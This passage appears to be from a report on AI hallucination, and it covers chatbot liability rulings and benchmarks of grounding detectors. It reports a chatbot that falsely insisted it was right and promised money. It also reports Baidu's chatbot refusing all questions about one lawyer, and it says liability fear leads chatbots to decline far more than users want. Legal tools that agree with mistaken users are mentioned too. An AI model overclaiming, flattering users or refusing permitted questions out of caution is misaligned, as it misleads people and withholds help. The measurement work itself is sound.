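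The aftermath of the ruling shows the limits of liability as a remedy. According to NetEase's *"AI answer" that wrongly gave lawyer "three years" ruled an infringement* (2026), Baidu apologised only after Li asked the court to enforce the judgment, and it has applied for a retrial. When asked about Li, Baidu's chatbot now replies that it found no relevant content, though it still answers questions about other lawyers. Li considers this a new harm. A company that fears lawsuits can protect itself by having its chatbot decline to answer far more often than customers would like.

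### Two cases that the company won

Cai's review *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, published by the privacy association IAPP in October 2026, compares four rulings from China, Germany and the United States, in which two of the claimants lost.

In the first of these cases, a student asked a Chinese chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the company argued that the chatbot's promise did not bind it, that it had taken reasonable care, and that the student had suffered no real loss. The court accepted all three defences in December 2025. It reasoned that a provider can't review every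 answer to unpredictable questions in every field, and that this one had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's normal safeguards. The court would expect more from services in areas such as healthcare or psychological counselling.

The American case began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included a false claim that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, which responded that it had warned users about errors and that Riehl had not believed the claim. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not proved negligence, and that he had suffered no loss.

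These rulings are compatible with *Moffatt*. Air Canada had the correct rule on its own website and only needed to check the chatbot against that. A company that runs a general chatbot has no such page for every university campus. Moffatt also lost money by relying on the answer, whereas the student and Walters couldn't show a loss. The argument for holding the deployer responsible is therefore strongest for assistants like the furniture shop's, which answer questions about the deployer's own rules.

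The courts disagree more about warnings. Warnings helped both companies that won, but the Munich court gave little weight to the idea that users know to check. Evidence on how people use search supports the Munich court. In 2025 the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

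Compensation claims give deployers only a weak financial reason to change. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812.02 from Air Canada, and most customers would give up much sooner. DLA Piper had found no comparable American decision by June 2026. Bad publicity probably cost Air Canada and Cursor more than any tribunal would have.

### Professionals who did not check

Those who favour deployer responsibility usually recommend human review. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026), the South African lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha expect their courts to find *Moffatt* persuasive and advise companies to introduce human oversight before the first local case. Chinese scholars quoted in Legal Daily's *Public attention turns to the “first AI large-model defamation case”* (2026) would allow lighter checks on entertainment news but require an authoritative database or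 several independent sources before a system links a person to a crime.

Lawyers should be good at reviewing a language model's output, because they know how to read a source, they sign what they file, and a judge can punish them for mistakes. Yet many have filed documents with citations that a model invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material, and it had passed 500 cases by late 2025. Some involve people who represented themselves. The count doesn't show how often lawyers' review fails, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many invented citations a lawyer caught in time.

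Bloomberg Law's *California Appeals Court Blasts Lawyer for AI-Generated Quotes* (2025) reports that nearly all the quotations in the opening brief in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, were fabricated. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his draft, then checked it for errors with other AI tools. He told the court he hadn't known AI could invent authorities. The judges replied that a lawyer must read the cases he cites, and that he plainly had not, according to a summary by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors. They fined him $10,000 and published the opinion as a warning. The problem has continued, and California Courts Newsroom's *'Worst Example of Misconduct'* (2026) reports that another California panel upheld $6,000 in sanctions over AI errors in a brief in June 2026.

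The consulting firm Deloitte made the same kind of mistake in a report for the Australian government, which paid about A$440,000 for it. The report examined a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. After it was published in July 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. One reference credited a colleague of his with a book on a subject he knew was outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, and it agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

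Invented citations are among the easiest hallucinations to catch, because a reviewer who looks for the case or book will find within minutes that it doesn't exist. These reviewers evidently didn't look, so a review process that depends on people choosing to open sources will probably do worse on subtler errors, such as a citation to a real page that states a slightly different rule from the one claimed.

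### What makes review work

Older research on automation helps explain the failures. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of people who monitor automated systems, many of them in flight simulators. People missed more system failures when they had other tasks at the same time. This affected experts as well as beginners, and practice or instructions alone did not fix it. A support agent who handles several chats while approving an assistant's drafts is in a similar position.

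Holding people accountable seems to reduce their errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some student volunteers in a simulated flight task that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These volunteers made fewer errors than the others. This is direct, if limited, support for making someone answerable. But the lawyers were already answerable for their citations, so accountability alone isn't enough.

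Rare errors are harder to find than common ones. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading drafts is a different task, but a reviewer who has just approved 80 good drafts may well stop reading closely.

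A detector can help by sorting the drafts first. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes for each of the 1,000 drafts in the earlier example.

| Drafts reviewed | Time | Bad drafts among them | Time per bad draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 135 flagged | 4.5 hours | 40 (30%) | 7 minutes |
| The 865 released | 29 hours | 10 (1.2%) | 2.9 hours |

Reviewing the flagged drafts is clearly worthwhile, but reviewing the rest takes a lot of time for each error caught, because bad drafts are about as rare among them as the tools were in the harder version of the search task. If the reviewer also missed 30% of these bad drafts, catching each one would take about four hours. Most deployers would do better to send certain topics to a person whatever the detector's score, and to accept that a few errors will get through on other topics.

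The two minutes must include time to read the source. A deployer can help by placing each claim beside the passage meant to support it. The claim about the week's grace would have no such passage, and the software should make that obvious instead of showing the nearest match. The reviewer also has to check that the passage is about the right person or company. Deployers can measure whether this works by occasionally inserting drafts with known errors and counting how many the reviewers approve.

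Complaints are another useful signal, because the person complaining has already identified the answer that needs checking. The publishers in Munich wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google told them to use an online form, which they did, and on 24 February it asked for more information. On 10 February, a search had produced another overview with much the same accusations. A Google employee who opened the law firm's page would have found that it never mentioned the publishers. Li had also complained to Baidu by letter, telephone and email before he sued.

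## How many unsupported answers pass the checks

In tests from 2026 alone, grounding checks missed anywhere from 1% to 90% of the answers that the source documents did not support. Two widely used detectors, Vectara's HHEM and LettuceDetect, missed between 39% and 77%. Judge models that read the documents directly usually missed fewer than 40%, but the ones that missed the fewest also flagged many good answers. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests, not between the detectors.

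### Errors that the annotators missed

Researchers measure a detector's recall against answers that people have labelled. If those people overlook an error, missing it does not lower the detector's scores, and catching it counts as a false positive, which lowers precision.

RAGTruth has many unlabelled errors. Two annotators labelled each answer independently and agreed on 91.8% of answers, according to the newsletter cobusgreyling, but annotators also agree when both miss an error. In 2025 Blue Guardrails, a company that sells a detector, released RAGTruth++, for which two annotators independently rechecked 408 of the answers. The number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Under the old labels, at most 86 of the 408 answers could have counted as bad.

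Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, relabelled nearly the whole RAGTruth test set, 2,675 answers, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model first picked out 1,546 answers where its labels differed from the original ones. Two of the researchers then reviewed those answers and found errors in 676 that the original annotators had marked as error-free. By their count, about 59% of the answers in the set contain errors, up from about 35% under the original labels, a 1.68-fold increase.

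The new labels also have weaknesses. A language model chose which answers the researchers reviewed, so the labels may favour detectors that use language models. The researchers left the other answers unchanged after spot-checking 70 of them, so an error that both the annotators and the language model missed probably still has no label. The researchers also later tested their own detector on the set.

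The old labels may also have made detectors more lenient. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's training answers, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) discloses that an open version of HHEM was too. If the training labels have the same gaps as the test labels, both detectors were trained on thousands of examples in which a small error counted as acceptable.

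### Recall on the new labels

RT4CHART, a detector built by Yu and colleagues, splits an answer into claims and checks each claim in two passes. In the local pass, it cuts the documents into overlapping windows of 25 sentences, and a judge model decides whether each window supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. RT4CHART labels the claim contradicted if any window contradicts it. If none does, one supporting window is enough to label the claim supported.

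In the global pass, the judge reads the documents in full and decides again, using the local result only as a hint about where to look. One unsupported claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

The global pass helps when the evidence is spread over several sentences. In one example, the answer is that verified new customers can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the source restricts the extension to the trial plan, another restricts it to verified new users, and a third gives its length. No two-sentence window contains all three, so the local pass finds no support. The global pass combines them and accepts the claim. It still rejects a claim that the trial includes priority email support, which is not in the source.

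| Detector | Recall, RAGTruth++ | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Recall, RAGTruth-Enhance | Precision, RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART, GLM-4.7 as judge | 0.983 | 0.808 | 0.992 | 0.663 |
| RT4CHART, GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.718 | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o mini with a single prompt | 0.630 | 0.861 | – | – |
| Vectara | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.608 | 0.894 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.233 | 0.921 | 0.545 | 0.907 |
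| MetaQA | 0.216 | 0.941 | 0.102 | 0.853 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.143 | 0.843 | 0.167 | 1.000 |

On RAGTruth++, Vectara's detector would have let through 73% of the bad answers, LettuceDetect 77% and SelfCheckGPT 86%. LettuceDetect's F1 was 0.37, compared with the 0.79 its developers had measured on the old labels. The two scores also come from different sets of answers, because RAGTruth++ leaves out those that turn business records into prose, where errors seem easier to catch.

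The comparison puts some of the competing methods at a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues had to adapt MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT, which weren't designed to check an answer against fixed documents. SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same question several more times and compares the results, so it can't catch a fabrication that the model repeats every time. Vectara's detector is built for the task, but it scored each answer as a whole, at the recommended threshold of 0.5. It raised no false alarms on RAGTruth++, so a deployer could probably raise the threshold and catch more errors while adding few false alarms.

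The third row of the table shows that with one prompt and no splitting into claims, GPT-4o mini caught 63% of the bad answers, more than twice Vectara's share. Most of RT4CHART's lead over the older detectors therefore seems to come from using a language model as the judge. RT4CHART's full procedure adds nine points of recall over the single prompt, six of them from the global pass. It helps much more with finding the faulty words. The F1 for overlap with the annotators' marks was 0.40 for RT4CHART and 0.08 for the single prompt.

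Published figures also differ because researchers measure recall in different ways. For the same output on RAGTruth-Enhance, LettuceDetect's recall is 0.545 if marking any part of a bad answer counts as a success, but 0.294 if recall is the share of characters it marked out of those it should have marked.

### The price of higher recall

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger and more expensive open model, almost eliminated misses. On RAGTruth++, the increase in false alarms looks acceptable. For every 100 bad answers in the set, the GPT-4o mini version caught 72 and wrongly flagged 13 good ones, while the GLM version caught 98 and wrongly flagged 23.

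The trade-off is much worse on RAGTruth-Enhance. About 59% of those answers are bad, so a program that flagged every answer would have a precision of about 0.59. The GLM version had a precision of 0.663. Based on the published figures, it must have flagged roughly 72% of the good answers, and the GPT-4o mini version roughly 37%, which is too many for either version to be used to block answers.

Yu and colleagues recommend RT4CHART for auditing, where a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look. A team could rerun it on a fixed set of questions after each change to the prompt or the search, at about one cent per answer. For that purpose, a recall of 0.92 may be worth the many false alarms.

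*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off using its own benchmark, TRIVIA+, built from 3,224 answers, 35% of them bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, caught 82% of the bad answers with a precision of 60%. Those figures imply it also flagged about 29% of the good ones.

### Tests made of hard cases

The most pessimistic figure commonly cited comes from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which reported that even the best detectors had accuracies near 50%. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of good answers that a detector correctly releases. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 58%.

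Bao and colleagues chose source passages on which five popular detectors disagreed most about the summaries, since they saw little value in paying experts to label obvious errors. These cases show where detectors struggle, but they can't be used to estimate a miss rate for ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't mean that half of all unsupported answers get past a detector. Bao and colleagues give a similar caution about their rankings.

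When the experts worked independently, their agreement in some batches was no better than chance, but it rose considerably after they discussed their differences. Much of the disagreement was over two intermediate labels, "questionable" for disputed cases and "benign" for additions that a reader would accept or welcome, such as correct background knowledge. Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as bad and benign ones as good.

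A year later, Tamber and colleagues, several of whom had worked on FaithBench, left out both groups. With much the same prompt, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 56% in the first study and 63% in the second. Part of that rise probably came from dropping the borderline cases.

Tamber and colleagues also tested detectors on three easier datasets. No method averaged more than 78% across those three and FaithBench. On FaithBench alone, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest among the judge models given no examples, at 69%.

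They then showed the judge FaithBench's nine other summaries of the same article, each by a different model, along with the experts' notes on each. This method, FaithJudge, raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84%. With it, the judge missed 74 (19%) of the 396 summaries with a clear, unwanted hallucination and wrongly flagged 27 (13%) of the 203 faithful summaries.

FaithJudge was designed to rank language models, and it needs people to annotate several answers based on the same source, so it isn't practical for an assistant that searches millions of pages. But the furniture shop's assistant answers questions from a single returns page all day. If an employee annotated nine of those answers, the shop could show them to a judge every time the assistant used the page. None of these studies tested this, and customers' questions vary more than requests for a summary, but it looks easy to try.

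### Planted errors and long documents

Finding and labelling natural errors is expensive, so many researchers plant errors in correct text. Detectors can find planted errors much more easily than natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a version of the open model Mistral 7B separately on each of several datasets. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where a language model had written wrong answers on request, but 0.671 on questions from RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the errors occurred naturally. A vendor that quotes an accuracy of 99% may have tested on planted errors.

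A judge's score depends just as much on where the labels come from. When Chen and colleagues used a language model's verdicts as the correct labels, a judge with a similar prompt reached an F1 of 0.929, but the same judge reached 0.692 against human labels.

Long documents make detection harder. TRIVIA+ includes sources of up to 94,000 characters, far longer than those in RAGTruth. The specially trained Mistral's F1 fell from 0.725 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.504 on sources over 5,000. The plain judge's F1 fell less, from 0.712 to 0.621. People find long sources difficult too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six votes on a sentence.

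Subtle planted errors can still be hard to detect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese, and tested 14 language models on it as detectors. One part consists of encyclopedia-style text with planted false statements and no source, so it tests for factual hallucination. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at about 85% in English and 84% in Chinese.

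The other part is closer to a support assistant's work. It consists of records of an assistant planning, calling software functions and reporting the results. The detector must decide whether everything in the record fits the user's request and the functions' output. The best accuracy was 72% in English (GPT-5.4) and 65% in Chinese (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Most models scored about 50% in Chinese, no better than guessing.

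Some of the low scores may reflect faulty examples. People who inspected a sample of the Chinese assistant records judged only 84% of the planted errors valid. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to natural errors. Qiu and colleagues ran the same models on 693 English records from another benchmark. Models with high recall on HaluCheck also tended to have high recall there, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation for accuracy was only 0.17, which makes the accuracy ranking a poor guide to which model to buy.

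### Comparisons run by sellers

Companies that sell detectors also publish comparisons, and their own products tend to score highest. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports results on PlaceboBench, the company's set of 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered each question from official European Medicines Agency documents, producing 483 answers. Six rival tools correctly classified between 53.6% (Vectara) and 62.3% (Amazon) of the answers, while Blue Guardrails' product correctly classified 94.4%.

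The rivals did even worse than the company's account suggests. The company notes that flagging every answer would give an accuracy of about 45%. Flagging nothing would therefore give about 55%, slightly more than Vectara's detector achieved. But the rivals' low accuracy is partly due to the settings. For tools that return a score, the company picked the threshold with the highest F1, which gives more weight to catching bad answers than to releasing good ones. A threshold chosen for accuracy would have reached at least about 55%, because it could have been set to release every answer.

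Accuracy also doesn't show how many bad answers a tool missed. A tool with 62% accuracy might have let through most of the bad answers or blocked most of the good ones. Because of its length limit, Microsoft's check ran on only 294 of the 483 answers, so the tools weren't all tested on the same set.

The gap between 62% and 94% is large enough to need independent confirmation. Blue Guardrails built both the benchmark and the winning detector, and a company is likely to apply the same idea of what counts as an error to both. Blue Guardrails also published the RAGTruth++ labels, so the same caution applies there. The two results that look worst for existing detectors therefore depend on a competitor's judgment. On RAGTruth-Enhance, which Yu and colleagues labelled themselves, Vectara's recall was 0.608 instead of 0.269, which is much better but still poor.

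A more favourable comparison has a similar problem. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) tested five kinds of detector on six datasets of questions and documents, and concluded that some consistently caught incorrect answers with high precision and recall. The Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) was among the best two on all six datasets. Cleanlab, which makes TLM, published the same comparison on its own site under the same title.

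Sardana also measured something different, counting any incorrect answer as a hallucination, whatever the documents contain. The study scores detectors by AUROC, so a detector can score well and still miss half the incorrect answers at the threshold a deployer uses. Results also varied greatly by subject. Several detectors worked well on questions about medical research, but only TLM and a plain judge model seemed useful on DROP, which requires counting and sorting facts from Wikipedia.

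Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* likewise puts the company's own product first, with a score of 0.766, ahead of MiniCheck at 0.752 and Microsoft at 0.648. A vendor that runs a comparison chooses the answers, labels and thresholds, and knows its own product much better than the others, so its product can come first without any dishonesty. A deployer can run a comparison suited to its own use by labelling a few hundred of its assistant's answers and testing every candidate on them.

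### From recall to released errors

Suppose a deployer has such measurements. Recall alone doesn't show what share of the answers that customers read are bad, because that also depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are bad, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate. The check releases a fraction p(1 − r) of all drafts that are bad and (1 − p)(1 − f) that are good. The share of bad answers among those released is therefore

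p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If an assistant writes 200 bad answers in every 1,000 drafts, p is 0.20. A check with a recall of 0.27 and no false alarms, roughly Vectara's result on RAGTruth++, stops 54 of the bad answers. It releases the other 146 along with all 800 good ones, so the share of bad answers falls from 20% of the drafts to 15.4% of the 946 released answers.

With RT4CHART's recall of 0.72 and an assumed false-alarm rate of 0.05, the check releases 56 bad answers and 760 good ones, and blocks 40 good ones. Bad answers fall to 6.9% of those released. The assumed false-alarm rate is generous, given the 37% implied by RAGTruth-Enhance. The next table applies the formula to other results, with p still at 0.20.

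| Source of the figures | r | f | Bad answers among those released | Good answers blocked per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 20.0% | 0 |
| Vectara, RAGTruth++ | 0.27 | 0 | 15.4% | 0 |
| RT4CHART, RAGTruth++ (f assumed) | 0.72 | 0.05 | 6.9% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, TRIVIA+ | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.0% | 232 |
| FaithJudge, FaithBench | 0.81 | 0.13 | 5.2% | 104 |
| RT4CHART, RAGTruth-Enhance | 0.92 | 0.37 | 3.1% | 296 |

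The rows come from different tests, so they aren't a ranking of the detectors, but they show how much false alarms matter. The judge on TRIVIA+ stops 20 more bad answers than RT4CHART in the row above, yet the share of bad answers among those released barely improves because the judge also removes so many good ones.

Reducing the assistant's mistakes can help as much as a better detector. If the deployer keeps the detector with a recall of 0.27 but halves the share of bad drafts to 10%, the share of bad answers among those released falls from 15.4% to 7.5%, and no good answers are lost. This assumes that recall stays the same, but it may fall, since the remaining mistakes are probably subtler than the ones that disappeared.

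### The errors that get through most

The passages that the RAGTruth annotators overlooked give some idea of what a careful reader misses. Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 passages they had added:

| Kind of error | Share of added passages |
|---|---|
| Generalisation beyond the source | 38.6% |
| Wrong number or faulty logic | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% |
| Prior knowledge replacing the source | 8.1% |
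| Other | 10.3% |

In one case, 95 passengers and five crew had fallen ill according to the source, 100 people in total, but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, the model changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe, as it appeared in the source, to the more familiar John Doe. The third source was about whether a student fraternity could sue a magazine. According to that source, the fraternity would have to establish its losses, but the model wrote that the fraternity could not show any financial harm.

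People missed these errors, and detectors struggle with some of the same kinds. RT4CHART may accept a firm statement when the source is tentative, as long as both are about the same thing. For example, it might accept "we will waive the collection fee" from the assistant when the furniture shop's returns page reads "we may waive the collection fee". A customer who relied on that answer could still be charged.

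RT4CHART also has trouble telling contradictions from unsupported additions. On RAGTruth-Enhance, it identified only 41% of the answers that contradicted their source as contradictions. It probably flagged many of the others as unsupported, since it caught 92% of all bad answers. A deployer who wants to block contradictions but only attach a warning to additions would therefore let many contradictions through with a warning.

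In HaluCheck's assistant records, planning errors were the hardest to find. The 14 models missed on average about 27% of them, compared with 18% of errors in calling a function and 16% of errors in reading its result. A misread result leaves an obvious mismatch, as in one record where a database returned the ID number 5 and the assistant reported 8. Planning errors can be harder to notice because they can look like common sense. For example, an assistant asked to find a film with a certain Australian actor decided to check Australian productions first, although nothing in the request or the search results suggested it. An assistant that starts from such a premise may search in the wrong place and then accurately report what it finds, and a grounding check that covers only the results and the final answer will have nothing to flag.

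## Whether an answer that the sources support is also correct

A perfect grounding check would flag every claim that the supplied documents don't support, and nothing else. An assistant that searches in the wrong place and accurately reports what it finds would still get past it. If the furniture shop had such a check, all five of these answers would pass.

| Problem | Situation | Answer that passes |
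|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | The retrieved page gives a 30-day limit, but the shop cut it to 14 days last month | "You can return it within 30 days." |
| Missing document | The retrieved page gives the general limit. The search missed a page that excludes made-to-order sofas, which is what the customer bought | "You can return items within 30 days." |
| Dropped qualifier | The page reads "We collect large items from your home for a $40 fee" | "We collect large items from your home." |
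| Misattributed citation | The payments page, not the returns page, gives 14 days for refunds | "Refunds take 14 days", with a link to the returns page |
| False premise | The customer asks how to claim under the shop's ten-year guarantee. The guarantee lasts five years, but the retrieved page only explains how to claim | The correct steps for making a claim |

The detector misses the misattributed citation only if it compares the claim with all the documents together, as Amazon's does by default. Comparing each claim with the page it links to would catch the error. A dropped qualifier is harder to catch, because the source often still entails a sentence that leaves out a detail, and no answer can repeat every condition. In the other three cases, neither the answer nor the documents contain the information that would expose the error.

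### Whether the documents contain an answer

Engineers often judge a search by how relevant its results are, but a relevant document may not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the example of which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "404 Page Not Found" website error its name. A page about what the error means and why it occurs is highly relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory, unlike a page that traces the number to room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

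Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, turn this difference into a definition. A context C (the supplied documents) is *sufficient* for a question Q if and only if

there exists an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q, given the information in C

An entailment test checks whether the documents support a particular answer. The test for sufficiency needs no answer, so software can run it before the model writes anything. Documents that merely mention the topic don't pass. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

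A sufficient context can still contain a wrong answer. The page about room 404 is an example, because Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has called that story a complete myth. The shop's outdated returns page is another example.

Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 115 pairs of questions and contexts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition of sufficient context and one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. An entailment model agreed with only 83%, even though it also received the correct answers. The researchers then used Gemini to sort about 1,450 questions from three public test sets. In one set, Musique, every question comes with 20 passages chosen by the set's creators, yet Gemini rated the context insufficient for 55% of the questions.

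A judge model classed each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention. Supplying documents made the models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 19% with them. The rate fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Fewer abstentions are welcome if the documents contain the answers, but the models also answered when the documents didn't. According to Rashtchian and Juan, Google's open model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10% of questions without documents and to 66% with insufficient ones. The questions with insufficient documents were probably harder, so the documents may not account for the whole increase.

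A deployer could have the assistant refuse whenever the context is insufficient, but this would lose many correct answers. The larger models answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training or guessed right on a yes-or-no question, and sometimes the documents contained most of the information needed. For example, one question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The documents listed Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse but didn't mention that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series, and the model supplied that fact itself.

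Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and left out questions with false premises. They found that even when the documents contained enough information to answer, the models answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Better retrieval therefore can't remove every error, though a grounding check might catch those that contradict the documents.

A sufficiency test would not have helped the customer with the made-to-order sofa. The general returns page appears to answer her question completely, so the context counts as sufficient. The shop could instead have its software fetch the list of exclusions every time it fetches the returns page.

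### Wrong answers that begin with the search

The number of supported answers that are wrong depends heavily on what the search returns. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, measured this with 100 difficult questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The answers come from the state's Criminal Charge Book, a reference work for judges. They split the book into 4,876 passages and wrote each question to depend on one passage but share as few words with it as possible.

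The study compared three *embedding models*, the programs that turn text into lists of numbers for searches like Yelp's. It paired each one with each of two language models and put every question to all six combinations, a setup called a *factorial design*. The rest of the system stays the same, so when two combinations differ in only one model, any consistent difference in their results comes from that model.

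A judge model, GPT-5.2, decided whether each answer was correct and whether the retrieved passages supported it. Butler and Butler then assigned each failure to one stage:

- If the passages do not support the answer, it is a hallucination, even if it is correct.
- If the passages support a wrong answer and the search missed the needed passage, it is a retrieval error.
- If the passages support a wrong answer even though the search found the needed passage, it is a reasoning error.

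| Embedding model | Language model | Needed passage found | Answer supported | Answer correct | Supported but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 95% | 95% | 0–5% |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 97% | 93% | 4–7% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 96% | 77% | 19–23% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | GPT-5.2 | 52% | 87% | 76% | 11–24% |
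| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 92% | 75% | 17–25% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | GPT-5.2 | 53% | 82% | 73% | 9–27% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. In the third row, 96 answers were supported and 77 were correct, so at least 19 were supported but wrong. A perfect grounding check on that system would have released all 96, and about one in five would have misstated the law. With Kanon 2 and the same language model, at most five of the 95 released answers would have been wrong.

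Using Kanon 2 instead of OpenAI's embedding model raised the share of correct answers by an average of 17.5 points. Switching the language model changed that share by only 1.6 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.50). Better retrieval also reduced hallucinations, from an average of about 11% with the two general-purpose embedding models to 4% with Kanon 2. Most of that improvement came from GPT-5.2, which seems to add more of its own material when the passages don't help.

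Butler and Butler conclude that the choice of embedding model matters most, but the evidence comes from a single product, Kanon 2. The other two embedding models differed by only 2.5 points. Butler and Butler disclose that they founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2. They also wrote questions that avoid the wording of the passages, which makes retrieval unusually difficult. The two language models they compared were among the strongest then available, which left little room for a difference. A deployer choosing between a strong language model and a weak one might find that the choice matters more than it did in this test. Isaacus has released the questions and code, so others can check the results.

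The result is still useful to a deployer whose grounding check rarely flags an answer. In the third row, only 4% of answers lacked support, and someone who looked only at that figure would think the system was working well.

### Commercial legal research tools

Lawyers can buy systems that retrieve cases and statutes and write an answer with citations. Among the companies that sell them, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues collected and tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), and a law journal published the final version in 2025.

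The Stanford and Yale researchers took 40 questions unchanged from existing collections and wrote or adapted another 162. They registered all 202 publicly before running the test, so they could not pick questions based on the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

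People graded the answers by hand and labelled an answer *incorrect* if it contained any false information. They also checked the citations of correct answers. For example, a correct answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is *grounded* if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this, *ungrounded* if it has no citation, and *misgrounded* if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Incorrect and misgrounded answers count as hallucinations. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete.

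Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a stricter sense than is usual in software. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the model summarises it faithfully, a grounding check passes the answer, but they count it as misgrounded.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

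All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents. But direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI (both Thomson Reuters products) were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain a mistake.

The researchers also looked for the causes of each hallucination. They had to infer these from the output because the products are closed, and several could apply to one answer.

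| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A grounding check might have caught many of Westlaw's errors, because the tool often found the right case but described it incorrectly. For instance, one answer cited a Supreme Court case to support the claim that the Court treats collateral as a return of part of a fraudulent loan, but the Court held the opposite in that case. Lexis+ AI more often relied on the wrong source. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about defendants who misunderstood the facts, it used a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

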